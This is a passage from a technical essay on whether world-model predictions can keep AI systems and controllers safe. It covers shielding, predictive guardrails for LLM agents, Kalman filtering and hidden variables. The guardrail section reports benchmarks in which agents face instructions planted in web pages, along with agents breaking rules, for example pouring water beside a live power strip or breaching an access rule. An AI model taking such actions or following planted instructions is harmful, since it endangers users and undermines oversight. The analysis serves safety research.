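This experiment measured how efficiently the system used its measurements. A separate test of whether the horizon could keep a system out of unsafe states was inconclusive. The failure rate did not depend on how often the system took measurements, apparently because the controller was too weak to stay safe even with recent measurements.

### Tests on published models

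Most of the results above come from people testing their own models. Wang also tested models from other groups, and those results are independent of the models' developers, though not of the certificate's developer.

The largest test covered 84 published versions of TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues' world model for simulated control tasks. Wang estimated each version's horizon from its rate of error growth and compared that estimate with the number of steps before the actual error passed 20%, using 100 starting states per version. The estimate is simpler than the formula above but lacks the formula's guarantee.

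The method gave no horizon for half of the models, because small errors did not clearly grow inside them. Most of these models still drifted from the truth, since each step added new error. Of the other 42 models, 25 typically passed the 20% threshold within three steps. The actual horizon was usually a half or a third of the estimate. Only 11 of the 42 estimates were roughly right, with the actual horizon between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate.

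The estimates failed mainly for models whose error after one step was already close to the threshold. Their error hardly needed to grow to reach it, so its growth rate did little to predict the horizon. For the 15 models that typically lasted at least five steps, the median ratio of actual to estimated horizon was 0.94, although Wang chose this grouping after seeing the results. The estimates did not become steadily more accurate with model size across versions with 1 million to 317 million parameters, but Wang had only one version of each size to test.

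Wang found a more extreme case in V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta for controlling robots. The growth rate implied a horizon of about nine steps, but on 40 recorded episodes from a real robot, the error exceeded the 20% threshold after one step. The median one-step error was 0.63, compared with 0.74 for assuming that nothing had changed. Over eight steps, the error rose slowly from 0.62 to 0.77.

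The 20% threshold may be an unfair test of this model, because its internal description of the scene normally changes by about 0.68 from one step to the next. Wang also notes that the model is meant to rank actions, and in one example it rated the robot's actual action above random ones. That may be enough for a planner choosing how to reach for a cup, but it gives a gatekeeper little basis for deciding whether the arm will stay at least 5 cm from someone's hand.

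The tolerance also has to suit the task. One TD-MPC2 agent had an estimated horizon of between five and six steps at a tolerance of 20%, but its performance began to fall when it replanned every second step instead of every step. Wang estimates that the task needed a tolerance of about 5%, and proves that no analysis of the dynamics alone can determine this number. The reservoir's engineers can take the tolerance directly from the 50 cm margin, but if their model predicts codes instead of water levels, they first have to work out how large an error in the code corresponds to 50 cm of water.

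## Do world-model safety checks work on long agent tasks?

An AI agent that works on a computer can do harm with an action that looks routine. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a lighting program, which needs a particular version of the graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install a newer driver so it can train a machine-learning model. The installation would succeed, but the lighting program would stop working. A safety check that only blocks dangerous-looking commands would let the installation through. To catch the problem, the check has to predict how the new driver would affect the earlier work.

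Several research groups have built world-model safety checks, often called predictive guardrails. The checks made agents much safer in the developers' own tests, but an independent study found smaller and less consistent gains.

### Simulating the next thirty steps

The version closest to the theory comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) trains a task policy to earn the reward and a backup policy to avoid breaking the safety rules. Before each action, a learned world model simulates 512 possible futures under the task policy. The agent takes the task policy's action if enough of those futures are safe, and the backup policy's action otherwise.

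In the experiments, the chance of a violation over the next 30 steps had to be at most 10%. With an allowance of 9 percentage points for error in the estimate, at least 99% of the simulated futures had to be safe. The simulations covered only the first 15 steps, because longer rollouts accumulate too much error. A separate network, the safety critic, estimated the risk beyond that point. The critic learns from the world model, so it can inherit the model's errors.

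The accompanying guarantee uses the bound Tδ in reverse, dividing the allowed error by the number of steps T to get the largest allowed δ. To keep the estimate within 9 percentage points over 30 steps, the total variation distance δ must be at most 0.09/30 = 0.003 in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety.

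The shield reduced violations in all five Atari games tested, compared with the same agent without a shield. Each game had one training run of ten million steps. The reduction was 97% in *KungFuMaster* (from 427,476 to 10,936) but only 21% in the racing game *Enduro*, where two agents with neither a shield nor a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The counts cover all of training, including the early period when the world model had learned little.

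The shield and the task policy can also conflict. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), a simulated robot's task policy kept steering through a hazard while the shield kept braking, so the robot never took the safe route around it. Penalising the task policy for predicted violations helped. On the easiest navigation task, the shielded agent with this penalty averaged 9,354 violations over a million frames, compared with 24,996 for an unshielded agent that also learned from penalties. On a harder task, it had 43% fewer violations but earned about a third less reward.

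### Predicting consequences in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the agent's last seven steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating an obstacle that the agent cannot undo. The model then lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

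Chen and colleagues consider rollouts unreliable when screens change or attackers interfere, so they make the long-term prediction a single judgement, with no intermediate states to check.

With this guardrail, an agent followed safety rules in 99% of tasks on OS-Harm, a set of tests for computer-using agents, up from 87%. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both. But Chen and colleagues class the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so the largest gain is weak evidence of how well the guardrail works over long horizons.

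The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. The OS-Harm percentages fit a split of 44 tasks with long-term risks and 56 with short-term ones. Without a guardrail, the agent committed violations on only three of the 44 long-term tasks, and *SafePred* prevented all three. A general safety prompt also prevented them, but with it the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives *SafePred*'s completion rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, but that is its rate for the whole benchmark, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from all completed tasks leaves 11 long-term ones, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

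Xiong and colleagues trained a model, VANGUARD, to summarise how an agent's run is likely to continue and then use the summary to judge whether the run is safe. The training data came from 75,180 points in simulated runs, which GPT-5.5 labelled. They rewarded the model both for summaries that matched what happened next and for summaries that helped it reach the right judgement.

Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 39.7% of cases on average without a guardrail, 23.0% with six other defences, and 7.1% with VANGUARD. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests long-term planning by computer-using agents, where the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. VANGUARD did not reduce the share of harmless tasks completed on the one benchmark that measured it. Giving more weight to the summaries' usefulness in training cut the failure rate further, but the share of harmless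 tasks completed fell from 68% to 46%.

When the researchers replaced VANGUARD's forecast with a summary of what actually happened next, the average failure rate on three of the benchmarks fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so most of the failures had some cause other than a wrong forecast. Forecasts from early in a run also could not replace later observations. The failure rate was 28.0% when VANGUARD saw only the first quarter of each run, 17.5% when it saw half, and 7.2% when it saw the whole run.

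### Does more prediction make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the steps between a prediction and a safe action in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

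Each agent worked with three levels of prediction. At the first level, it had no external world model. At the second, it could query a world model about an action but didn't have to follow the prediction. At the third, a gate checked each eligible action and sent rejected ones back for revision, much as *SafePred* does. The same language model usually served as both agent and world model.

The table shows adherence and completion scores on HarnessAudit, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The adherence score falls when the agent breaks rules, and the completion score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

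| Agent model | Adherence: no prediction | Optional | Required | Completion: no prediction | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The required check raised adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Optional prediction had no consistent effect. Some of these differences may be noise, because the Qwen agent's adherence score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 when Zhao and colleagues ran it three times without prediction, as a baseline for different world models.

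The required check raised adherence by 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash replaced Qwen's world model and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Both gains were smaller than when Qwen checked its own actions.

On the household tasks, even the required check gave no consistent benefit. The share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. Without prediction, the four agents completed 78% to 99% of the tasks, but at most 28% with confirmed safety.

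The check also raised the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per task. The average rose from 134,711 to 850,448 on digital workflows, or about 6.3-fold, and about 3.2-fold on household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another guardrail, likewise notes that look-ahead with a language model can require a lot of computation per action.

When prediction was optional, the agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital workflows and in at most 16% of household tasks. In the workflows, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

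### Why accuracy hides missed risks

Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions themselves, using recorded runs and seven language models. The predictor saw the run up to a certain point and the next proposed action, and had to predict whether a particular action would be risky. At horizon 1 this was the proposed action, and at horizon 6 it was the action five steps later. The longest horizon tested was 6 on HarnessAudit and 3 on IS-Bench.

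Several models identified far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first horizon, even though their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. For the proposed action, a predictor catches 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98%. For the action five steps later, it catches 10 and again raises 10 false alarms. Its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, falls from 80% to 20%, but its accuracy falls only to 95%. A predictor that called every action safe would also be 95% accurate.

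Recall probably falls because the predictor has less information. Many possible continuations contain no violation, so a model that cannot reliably predict what will happen may be most accurate if it answers "safe". The decline varied by model and step. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and some models' recall recovered at later horizons on the household tasks.

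Predicting step by step did not reliably help either. At horizon 6, with the full rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it predicted each step in turn than when it judged the distant action directly. But it caught fewer risks, so choosing the method by accuracy would have produced a worse safety check.

This test is harder than checking a fixed plan, because the predictor has to guess the agent's next actions as well as their effects. It also has to get the exact step right. If it expects a forbidden publication at step 4 and the agent publishes at step 3, it gets both steps wrong, although a warning one step early or late might still have been useful. The results therefore don't measure the world model's error alone.

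### Trying each action in a copy

Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model with a sandbox to measure the benefit of more accurate predictions. The system copied the environment in its current state, ran the proposed action in the copy and checked the outcome against the available safety rules. The gate then decided whether to allow the action in the live environment. Using the sandbox removed most of the one-step prediction error. The researchers also altered the world model's normal predictions in several ways. The table shows some of the results for the Qwen agent on HarnessAudit.

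| Information given to the agent and gate | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk judgement, irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions produced the highest adherence score, but only because the agent did very little. With Gemini, they led to perfect adherence and a completion score of 4.7, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

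In the test with irrelevant explanations, the original judgement of whether an action was risky stayed in place, so the gate could still block the right actions. Zhao and colleagues take this result as evidence that safety gains do not depend on what a prediction says, but it supports a narrower conclusion because only the explanation was irrelevant. The agent had no useful advice on what to do instead, which may be why it completed less.

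The sandbox did no better than the language model's predictions for Qwen or GLM. GLM's adherence score was 73.8 with the sandbox and 74.5 without it. Gemini's score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 with the sandbox. Accurate one-step outcomes helped one of the three agents, and all three still committed violations later in their runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that local evidence is not enough if later decisions do not follow it. But the later actions were also supposed to pass through the sandbox, so the violations must have got past the gate. The gate checked only eligible actions, which may have excluded some that mattered. The sandbox's safety checks may also have covered fewer rules than the final evaluation, or the evaluation may have found violations that appear only across several steps. The paper does not break down the remaining violations by cause.

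Even a perfect one-step check can approve an action that later leaves the agent with no safe option. Suppose an agent promises a customer a refund by noon, which breaks no rule. At noon it finds it has no authority to pay, so it must break either the spending rule or its promise. Exact one-step predictions keep a long run safe only if the gate checks every action against every rule and never approves an action that leads to a state with no safe next action. The water tank controller in *ModelPlex* meets these conditions in its model, where it can always drain the tank, but nobody has proved anything similar about the agents in this study.

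Some failures came from how the agent and gate used a prediction. In one household task with the normal world model, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model returned a suggestion to switch off the strip. The simulation did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's second output still included the live strip as a hazard but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. Both outputs included the hazard, so a better prediction of the physical outcome would not have changed much.

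In another case, an agent received a risk score of zero for a compliance report and filed it unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. These examples were selected, so they cannot show how common such failures are. They fit the view of Wang and colleagues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because a system can also make errors when it evaluates a prediction or acts on it.

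The study tested language models that judge risk in words, with gates that rely on a score, so it does not show how a formal model with a proven specification would perform. The sandbox is also an unusually favourable case, because an engineer can try an action on a copy of a folder of files, which is impossible with a reservoir or the person who will read an email.

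## How do new observations keep the error bounded?

An engineer can read a reservoir's gauge after each release, though she cannot test the release on a copy of the reservoir first. If the gauge is exact, hourly readings hold the error in the predicted level at 1 cm. Real gauges also have errors, from waves or worn parts, so she has to decide how to weigh each reading against the model's prediction. This task is called state estimation. The model predicts the next state, a measurement arrives, and the system corrects the prediction before the model predicts again.

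### Weighing a prediction against a reading

The best-known method is the Kalman filter. In the earth dam example, the crack widens faster the wider it gets, so an error in its estimated width grows too. Suppose the error grows by 10% an hour, so L = 1.1. Random events add a new error each hour, called process noise, with a variance of q = 0.01 mm² (standard deviation 0.1 mm). A sensor measures the crack every hour with an error variance of r = 0.04 mm² (standard deviation 0.2 mm). All these errors are independent and average zero.

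Let V be the variance of the error in the current estimate. Over the next hour the old error grows by a factor of L, which multiplies its variance by L², and the new error adds q. The predicted width therefore has an error variance of

P = L²V + q.

When the reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

The gain, K, ranges from 0, which leaves the prediction unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the reading. Lecture notes from the University of Reading (2026) present an equation of this form as the basis of many weather forecasting methods.

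The error in the new estimate is (1 − K) times the prediction error plus K times the sensor error, so its variance is (1 − K)²P + K²r. This is smallest when

K = P/(P + r), which gives V = (1 − K)P.

Putting this V back into the equation for P gives the variance of the next prediction. It stops changing when

P = L²Pr/(P + r) + q.

For the crack, the solution is P ≈ 0.031, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 mm. The gain is 0.44, and the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.13 mm. Without readings, the standard deviation would reach about 3,000 mm after 100 hours, even if the engineer knew the width exactly at the start.

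A large initial error has little effect on later predictions. If the first prediction has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the next three have standard deviations of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18 mm. Each cycle multiplies an existing error by L(1 − K), which is 1.1 × 0.56, or about 0.62. Errors still grow between readings as the crack grows, but each correction removes more error than that growth added. Because the combined factor is below 1, the error settles as it does in a stable system.

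Some error always remains. Sensor errors alone would leave a prediction error with a standard deviation of 0.09 mm, and process noise alone would leave one of 0.1 mm.

A safety margin has to be several times the standard deviation of the error. To keep the chance of exceeding the margin at one in a million over 1,000 hours, the engineer has to keep it at about one in a billion per hour. If the errors are normally distributed, that takes a margin of about six standard deviations, or 1.1 mm. That margin is small, but few engineers have enough data to know that their errors are still normally distributed that far from the mean.

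### How often must the system look?

The sensor on the crack might take readings less often than every hour. The table gives the prediction's standard deviation just before each reading, when it is largest.

| Hours between readings | Standard deviation of prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 mm |
| 5 | 0.40 mm |
| 10 | 0.72 mm |
| 20 | 2.0 mm |
| 50 | 35 mm |

Taking observations at any regular interval keeps the error bounded, but the bound soon becomes useless as the interval grows. If the gatekeeper can tolerate an error of 1 mm and the engineer wants three standard deviations to fit within that limit, the sensor has to take a reading at least every three hours.

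Readings that go missing at random are worse. Suppose a wireless link delivers each hourly reading with probability p. The chance that the next n readings all fail to arrive is (1 − p)ⁿ, and over those hours the error variance grows by a factor of about L²ⁿ. The product of the two is [(1 − p)L²]ⁿ. If (1 − p)L² is above 1, longer gaps contribute more and more to the expected variance, which then has no limit. It stays bounded only if

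p > 1 − 1/L².

The threshold is about 17% for the crack and 75% for an error that doubles every step. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues proved in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) that the threshold is exact for a system with one variable. They simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, whose threshold is 36%, and the error behaved very differently at arrival rates of 30% and 40%. In systems with several variables, applying the formula to the size of the largest eigenvalue gives only a lower bound on the threshold.

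When the arrival rate is just above the threshold, the error is bounded but can still be large. At a rate of 20%, the bounds of Sinopoli and colleagues put the crack's expected variance between 0.31 and 0.60, which is 10 to 19 times its value with a reading every hour.

One reading every 50 hours keeps the variance bounded, but a random 10% of hourly readings does not, because random losses occasionally leave enormous gaps between readings. The variance from these gaps dominates the average even if most runs go well. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value* shows that the chance of a large variance falls as a power of its size. For the crack, a tenfold larger variance is about 4,000 times rarer when half the readings arrive, but only about 15 times rarer when a fifth arrive.

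That analysis also covers losses that come in bursts, where the average arrival rate can be misleading. A link that works for seven days and then fails for two delivers 78% of its readings, but an error in the estimated crack width grows about 97-fold during the two-day outage.

The expected variance may be the wrong quantity for a safety case. In *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) study the probability that the variance stays below a chosen limit, which is closer to what a specification needs. The variance depends on which readings arrived and not on their values, so a gatekeeper can compute it during a gap in the readings and stop approving actions when it gets too large. This helps only if waiting is safe, which it may not be, because the crack keeps widening in the meantime.

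### How weather centres correct their forecasts

A global weather model's state has around a billion numbers, so forecasters avoid computing the full table of how errors in those numbers vary together, which would have a billion billion entries.

The ensemble Kalman filter estimates those relationships from a modest number of model runs, each starting from a slightly different state. When observations arrive, the filter uses the spread of the runs to set the size of the correction to each variable, including variables that no instrument measured. Suppose three runs of a river model predict levels of 10, 12 and 14 m at a gauge, with upstream flows of 100, 110 and 120 m³ per second. In these runs, each extra metre at the gauge goes with an extra 5 m³ per second upstream. If the gauge reading raises the estimated level by 1 m, the filter also raises the estimated flow by 5 m³ per second.

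Most global forecasting centres use a different method, 4D-Var. Bonavita and Lean (2021), in *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*, describe it as finding the model trajectory that best fits both the previous short forecast and all the observations from a window of typically 6 to 12 hours. Suppose the previous forecast put the crack at 10 mm, and readings one and two hours later are 12.1 and 13.31 mm. If the crack grows by exactly 10% an hour, both readings imply that it started at 11 mm. With equal variances, 4D-Var would choose the starting width x that minimises

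(x − 10)² + (1.1x − 12.1)² + (1.21x − 13.31)²,

which is about 10.73 mm. The last reading has the most influence because growth has magnified the difference between the possible starting widths.

This simple version treats the model as exact within the window, so any error in the dynamics ends up in the estimate of the starting state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used 4D-Var since November 1997. In early tests, ECMWF found that a 12-hour window had some advantages over a 6-hour one, but judged 24 hours unsuitable for its system at the time. ECMWF now runs 51 lower-resolution versions of 4D-Var as well, to estimate the uncertainty of the result, according to its *Data assimilation*.

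Forecasters call the corrected state an analysis, and they start each new forecast from a fresh one. ECMWF's machine-learning models run four times a day, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). The centre therefore replaces a 15-day forecast about 60 times before its last day arrives. A gatekeeper could likewise replace its predictions for a long plan as new observations arrive, discarding most of each prediction before the system acts on it.

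### When sensors cover only part of the state

A Kalman filter needs its readings to reveal, directly or indirectly, every part of the state in which errors grow. *Analysis of the 3DVAR Filter for the Partially Observed Lorenz '63 Model* (Law, Shukla and Stuart, 2012) shows that for Lorenz's three-variable convection equations, noisy measurements of one variable, x, can be enough. The paper uses 3DVar, a simpler filter with a fixed gain, which here never corrects y or z directly.

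To see why this can work, suppose the filter has x exactly right. Lorenz's equations then give the errors in the other two variables, e_y and e_z, these rates of change:

de_y/dt = −e_y − x·e_z

de_z/dt = x·e_y − (8/3)e_z.

If we multiply the first line by e_y and the second by e_z and add them, the terms containing x cancel, leaving −e_y² − (8/3)e_z², which is negative unless both errors are zero. The errors in the unmeasured variables therefore shrink by themselves, even though the whole system is chaotic.

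Law and colleagues proved that the error falls to about the size of the noise in the readings, provided the readings are frequent enough and the filter gives them enough weight. In one simulation with a noise level of 1, a starting error of about 10 fell to around 1 and stayed there.

They assumed an exact model. Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2024), in *Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems*, proved a version for learned models. In the long run, the average error is at most

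C × (measurement noise + the model's one-step error in the unmeasured part),

where C is a constant. The learned model has to be accurate only from one reading to the next, so it can be useless for long forecasts and still work inside a filter. The proof requires the true state to stay in a bounded region. It also requires that when two states differ, the unmeasured part of their difference one step later is smaller than the whole difference was before.

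This is encouraging for a gatekeeper because the horizon T does not appear in the bound. But the theorem gives no value for C, and it bounds only the average error, whereas a safety margin has to cover rare large errors.

Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024), in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*, tested the idea on a year of global weather (2023). They combined 3DVar with FourCastNet, a learned weather model whose long forecasts become unrealistic. Every six hours, the filter received noisy values from a sparse grid of locations and estimated the full state of about 20.7 million numbers. They also smoothed each forecast to keep the filter stable.

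The error stayed stable all year with observations every 500 km along the equator, or 0.31% of the state, but the filter failed after about 150 days with observations every 556 km, or 0.25%. The failure began near the eye of Typhoon Mawar, where FourCastNet predicted increasingly strong winds and the sparse observations did not correct them.

Their theorem explains how a small change in coverage can matter so much. It bounds the long-run error by a constant times

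(measurement noise + one-step model error)/(1 − λ),

where λ is the factor by which one whole cycle multiplies an error, like the 0.62 for the crack. As λ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity. The observations in this test came from the same reconstructed weather record that served as the truth, so real instruments would probably be harder to work with. It also seems significant that the filter failed in a typhoon, since a safety check has to work in extreme conditions, and an average over the globe would have hidden the problem at first.

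### Learned systems that do the correcting

Most AI weather models still start from an analysis that someone else produced, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). Several groups have trained networks to help with the correction step or replace it.

*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to run the ensemble that estimates how errors vary together, and a physics-based model to produce the central forecast. Over a month with real observations, this combination matched or outperformed a fully physics-based system except near the top of the modelled atmosphere, where false correlations in GraphCast's ensemble made the corrections worse.

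*FuXiWeather2* (2026) presents a system that continuously alternates between two networks, one that makes a six-hour forecast and one that corrects it with real observations. *Huracan* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, reports that a system whose only input is observations achieves accuracy comparable with ECMWF's ensemble forecasts. However, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), also from Microsoft, describes a significant gap between such systems and operational forecasts, and presents a regional system that it says is competitive. These results are mostly the developers' own and concern average forecast accuracy. A network that corrects states doesn't necessarily produce a variance that a gatekeeper could use to set its margin, although *Huracan* does produce an ensemble.

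### When a filter stops using its readings

A filter can receive a reading every hour and still drift away from the truth. Suppose the reservoir's gauge has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and an engineer sets the process noise to zero because she considers the model exact. The filter then gives every reading equal weight in estimating a fixed starting error, so after n readings the gain has fallen to 1/n. The standard deviation it reports is 2/√n cm, or 0.2 cm after 100 readings.

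The model actually misses 1 cm of inflow every hour. After n hours, the water is n cm above the model's original forecast, but the estimate from averaging all the readings is only about n/2 cm above it. The error therefore grows by half a centimetre an hour and uses up the 50 cm margin after 100 hours, compared with 50 hours without a gauge.

*Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (2018) defines filter divergence as an actual error far larger than the filter's own estimate of it. Ensemble filters are especially prone to divergence because a small ensemble usually underestimates the true spread. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) describes how the gain can then fall to zero over repeated cycles, until measurements no longer affect the estimate.

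The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which increases the filter's estimate of its uncertainty. Multiplicative inflation spreads the ensemble's members further from their average, mainly to compensate for a small ensemble. Additive inflation adds random noise to each member, mainly to compensate for errors in the model.

If the reservoir's engineer adds a variance of 2 cm² an hour, the gain settles at 0.5 instead of falling to zero. The predicted level is then 2 cm too low on average. Each correction halves this error to 1 cm, and the missing inflow adds another centimetre before the next reading.

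Too much inflation also reduces accuracy, because the estimate follows the gauge's random errors. In the crack example, the highest possible gain, 1, raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 0.18 to 0.24 mm, while a gain of 0 lets the standard deviation grow without limit. Overstating the model's uncertainty is therefore much safer than understating it when a sensor measures the dangerous variable directly.

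Inflation is less dependable when sensors cover only part of the state. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) notes that ensemble filters are stable with full observations but can diverge with sparse ones. In the worst cases, the estimates grow until they exceed the largest number the computer can store, even though the true state stays bounded. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) reports that a constant amount of inflation does not always prevent this, and presents a method that adds more inflation the further the filter strays.

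### Correcting the state or correcting the model

Inflation reduced the reservoir's average error to 2 cm but left the inflow figure wrong. To remove the cause of the error, the system has to change the model's dynamics as well as its state.

A common way to do this is to estimate the unknown inflow along with the level. After each reading, the filter corrects the level by half the residual (the difference between reading and prediction) and adds, say, a tenth of the residual to its inflow estimate. Random gauge errors push that estimate up and down about equally, but the missing inflow keeps pushing it up. After ten hours, the average error in the predicted level falls from 2 cm to about 0.13 cm, and the missing inflow falls from 1 cm an hour to about 0.04 cm an hour. Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek list several projects that similarly use machine learning to learn a physics-based model's errors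 or to estimate the state and the model together.

Correcting the model is riskier than correcting the state, because the same residual can come from a wrong model or a faulty gauge. Suppose the gauge is slipping and reads 1 cm lower each hour. The same procedure would lower the inflow figure until the predictions matched the false readings, and the gatekeeper would then approve releases that are too small. Even a gauge that always reads 30 cm too low would pull the estimate down by 30 cm. The residuals would then look normal, but only 20 cm of the margin would be left. Weather centres compare instruments to catch such errors. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* explains that measurements from weather stations, balloons, ships and buoys help detect biases in satellite data.

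The gatekeeper's proof may also no longer apply after the inflow figure is updated, because a new figure changes the verified model, whereas correcting the level does not. The engineer has to repeat the verification or prove safety in advance for a range of inflow figures. Data from ordinary days may also fix the model's errors on those days but not its errors in a flood.

### Harm that a reading cannot undo

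Both kinds of re-grounding happen only after an action has taken effect. If a release leaves the reservoir 10 cm higher than predicted but still below the limit, the next reading shows the difference and the next release can lower the water. If the water has already passed the limit and flooded a village, the reading still gives an accurate level but can't undo the flood.

Frequent readings can therefore keep the error in the estimated state from growing with the length of the sequence, but the risk of harm still grows. Each release of water adds another chance of a flood, and later readings cannot undo a flood that has happened.

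The same applies to an AI agent that deletes a folder with no backup. Listing the files afterwards fully corrects the model's state but doesn't restore the files. An observation just before the deletion is more useful because it could show that the folder holds someone's only copy of their work.

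## What accumulates when the model leaves a variable out?

Listing a folder's files before deleting it shows what the folder contains, but not whether anyone has a copy elsewhere. An observation can correct the model's errors only in variables that affect that observation, directly or indirectly. If approved actions keep changing a variable that affects no observation, the model's error in that variable goes uncorrected and can grow for as long as the system runs.

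### What readings can reveal

Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows the actions can work out its whole state from enough readings, even if the sensors don't measure every variable. For example, two readings of the reservoir's gauge an hour apart show how fast the water is rising, which the gauge doesn't measure directly.

Detectability is weaker than observability because it allows some variables to stay invisible, provided that errors in them die away by themselves. Suppose the motor that moves the reservoir's gates heats up when it runs, and no sensor measures its temperature. A model that starts with the wrong temperature will still be nearly right a few hours later, because the motor cools towards air temperature whatever its starting point. If damage never heals and never affects a reading, the system is not detectable, and therefore not observable either.

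### Ninety-nine correct predictions

Suppose a machine has a part that wears by 0.01 with every action and breaks when the wear reaches 1.0. Until then, the wear has no effect on how the machine works. The world model leaves out wear and is otherwise perfect. The gatekeeper approves 99 actions, and after each one the residual is exactly zero. It approves the hundredth action on the same grounds, and the part breaks.

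The same thing can happen in software. If every command an AI agent runs leaves behind a log file that fills 1% of the disk, each command works as predicted until the disk is full.

The 99 correct predictions are misleading because they aren't independent tests. Every action wears down the same part. Treating the predictions as independent would support an error rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, even though the next prediction is certain to be wrong. Using a new machine for each trial doesn't help if the trials are short. If a thousand machines each perform 50 actions, all 50,000 predictions will be correct, but every machine would still break at its hundredth action.

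### Why more readings do not help

Let h be the hidden variable. If each action multiplies it by L and adds d, then

h(t+1) = L·h(t) + d.

If h does not affect the readings, it does not affect the residual either, so a filter cannot use the residual to improve its estimate of h, whatever the gain. A model without h in effect assumes that h stays at zero, so the model's error is h itself. If h starts at zero, the error after T steps is d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), or dT when L is 1.

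With d = 0.01 and L = 0.98, the part recovers slightly between actions and its wear never exceeds 0.5, so leaving wear out of the model is harmless. With L = 1, the part breaks at the hundredth action. With L = 1.02, existing wear speeds up further wear, and the part breaks at the fifty-sixth action.

No other estimation method could do better from the same readings. If one machine wears by 0.01 per action and another doesn't wear at all, both give identical readings for the first 99 actions, so any method must give the same estimate of wear for both. After t actions the true values are 0.01t and 0, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.005t for one of the machines. More frequent or more accurate readings wouldn't change this, because they would still be identical for both.

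It helps to know that the part wears, even if no sensor can measure the wear. Suppose the engineer adds wear to the model but assumes 0.009 per action instead of 0.01. Her error still grows with every action, but only a tenth as fast as when the model left wear out. A gatekeeper that stopped before the estimated wear passed 0.85 would approve 94 actions, and the true wear would then be 0.94.

### The embankment behind the gauge

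An earth embankment soaks up water while the reservoir is high. If the level then falls quickly, the water in the soil cannot drain as fast. It keeps pushing outwards after the reservoir water that helped hold up the slope is gone, so the slope may crack or slip a little.

Suppose each rapid drawdown removes 2% of the embankment's original strength, and the embankment needs 60% of that strength to hold back a full reservoir. After 21 rapid drawdowns, only 58% remains. The embankment then gives way the next time the reservoir fills, possibly months later. The water is still 50 cm below the flood limit, at a level the gatekeeper has approved many times before without trouble.

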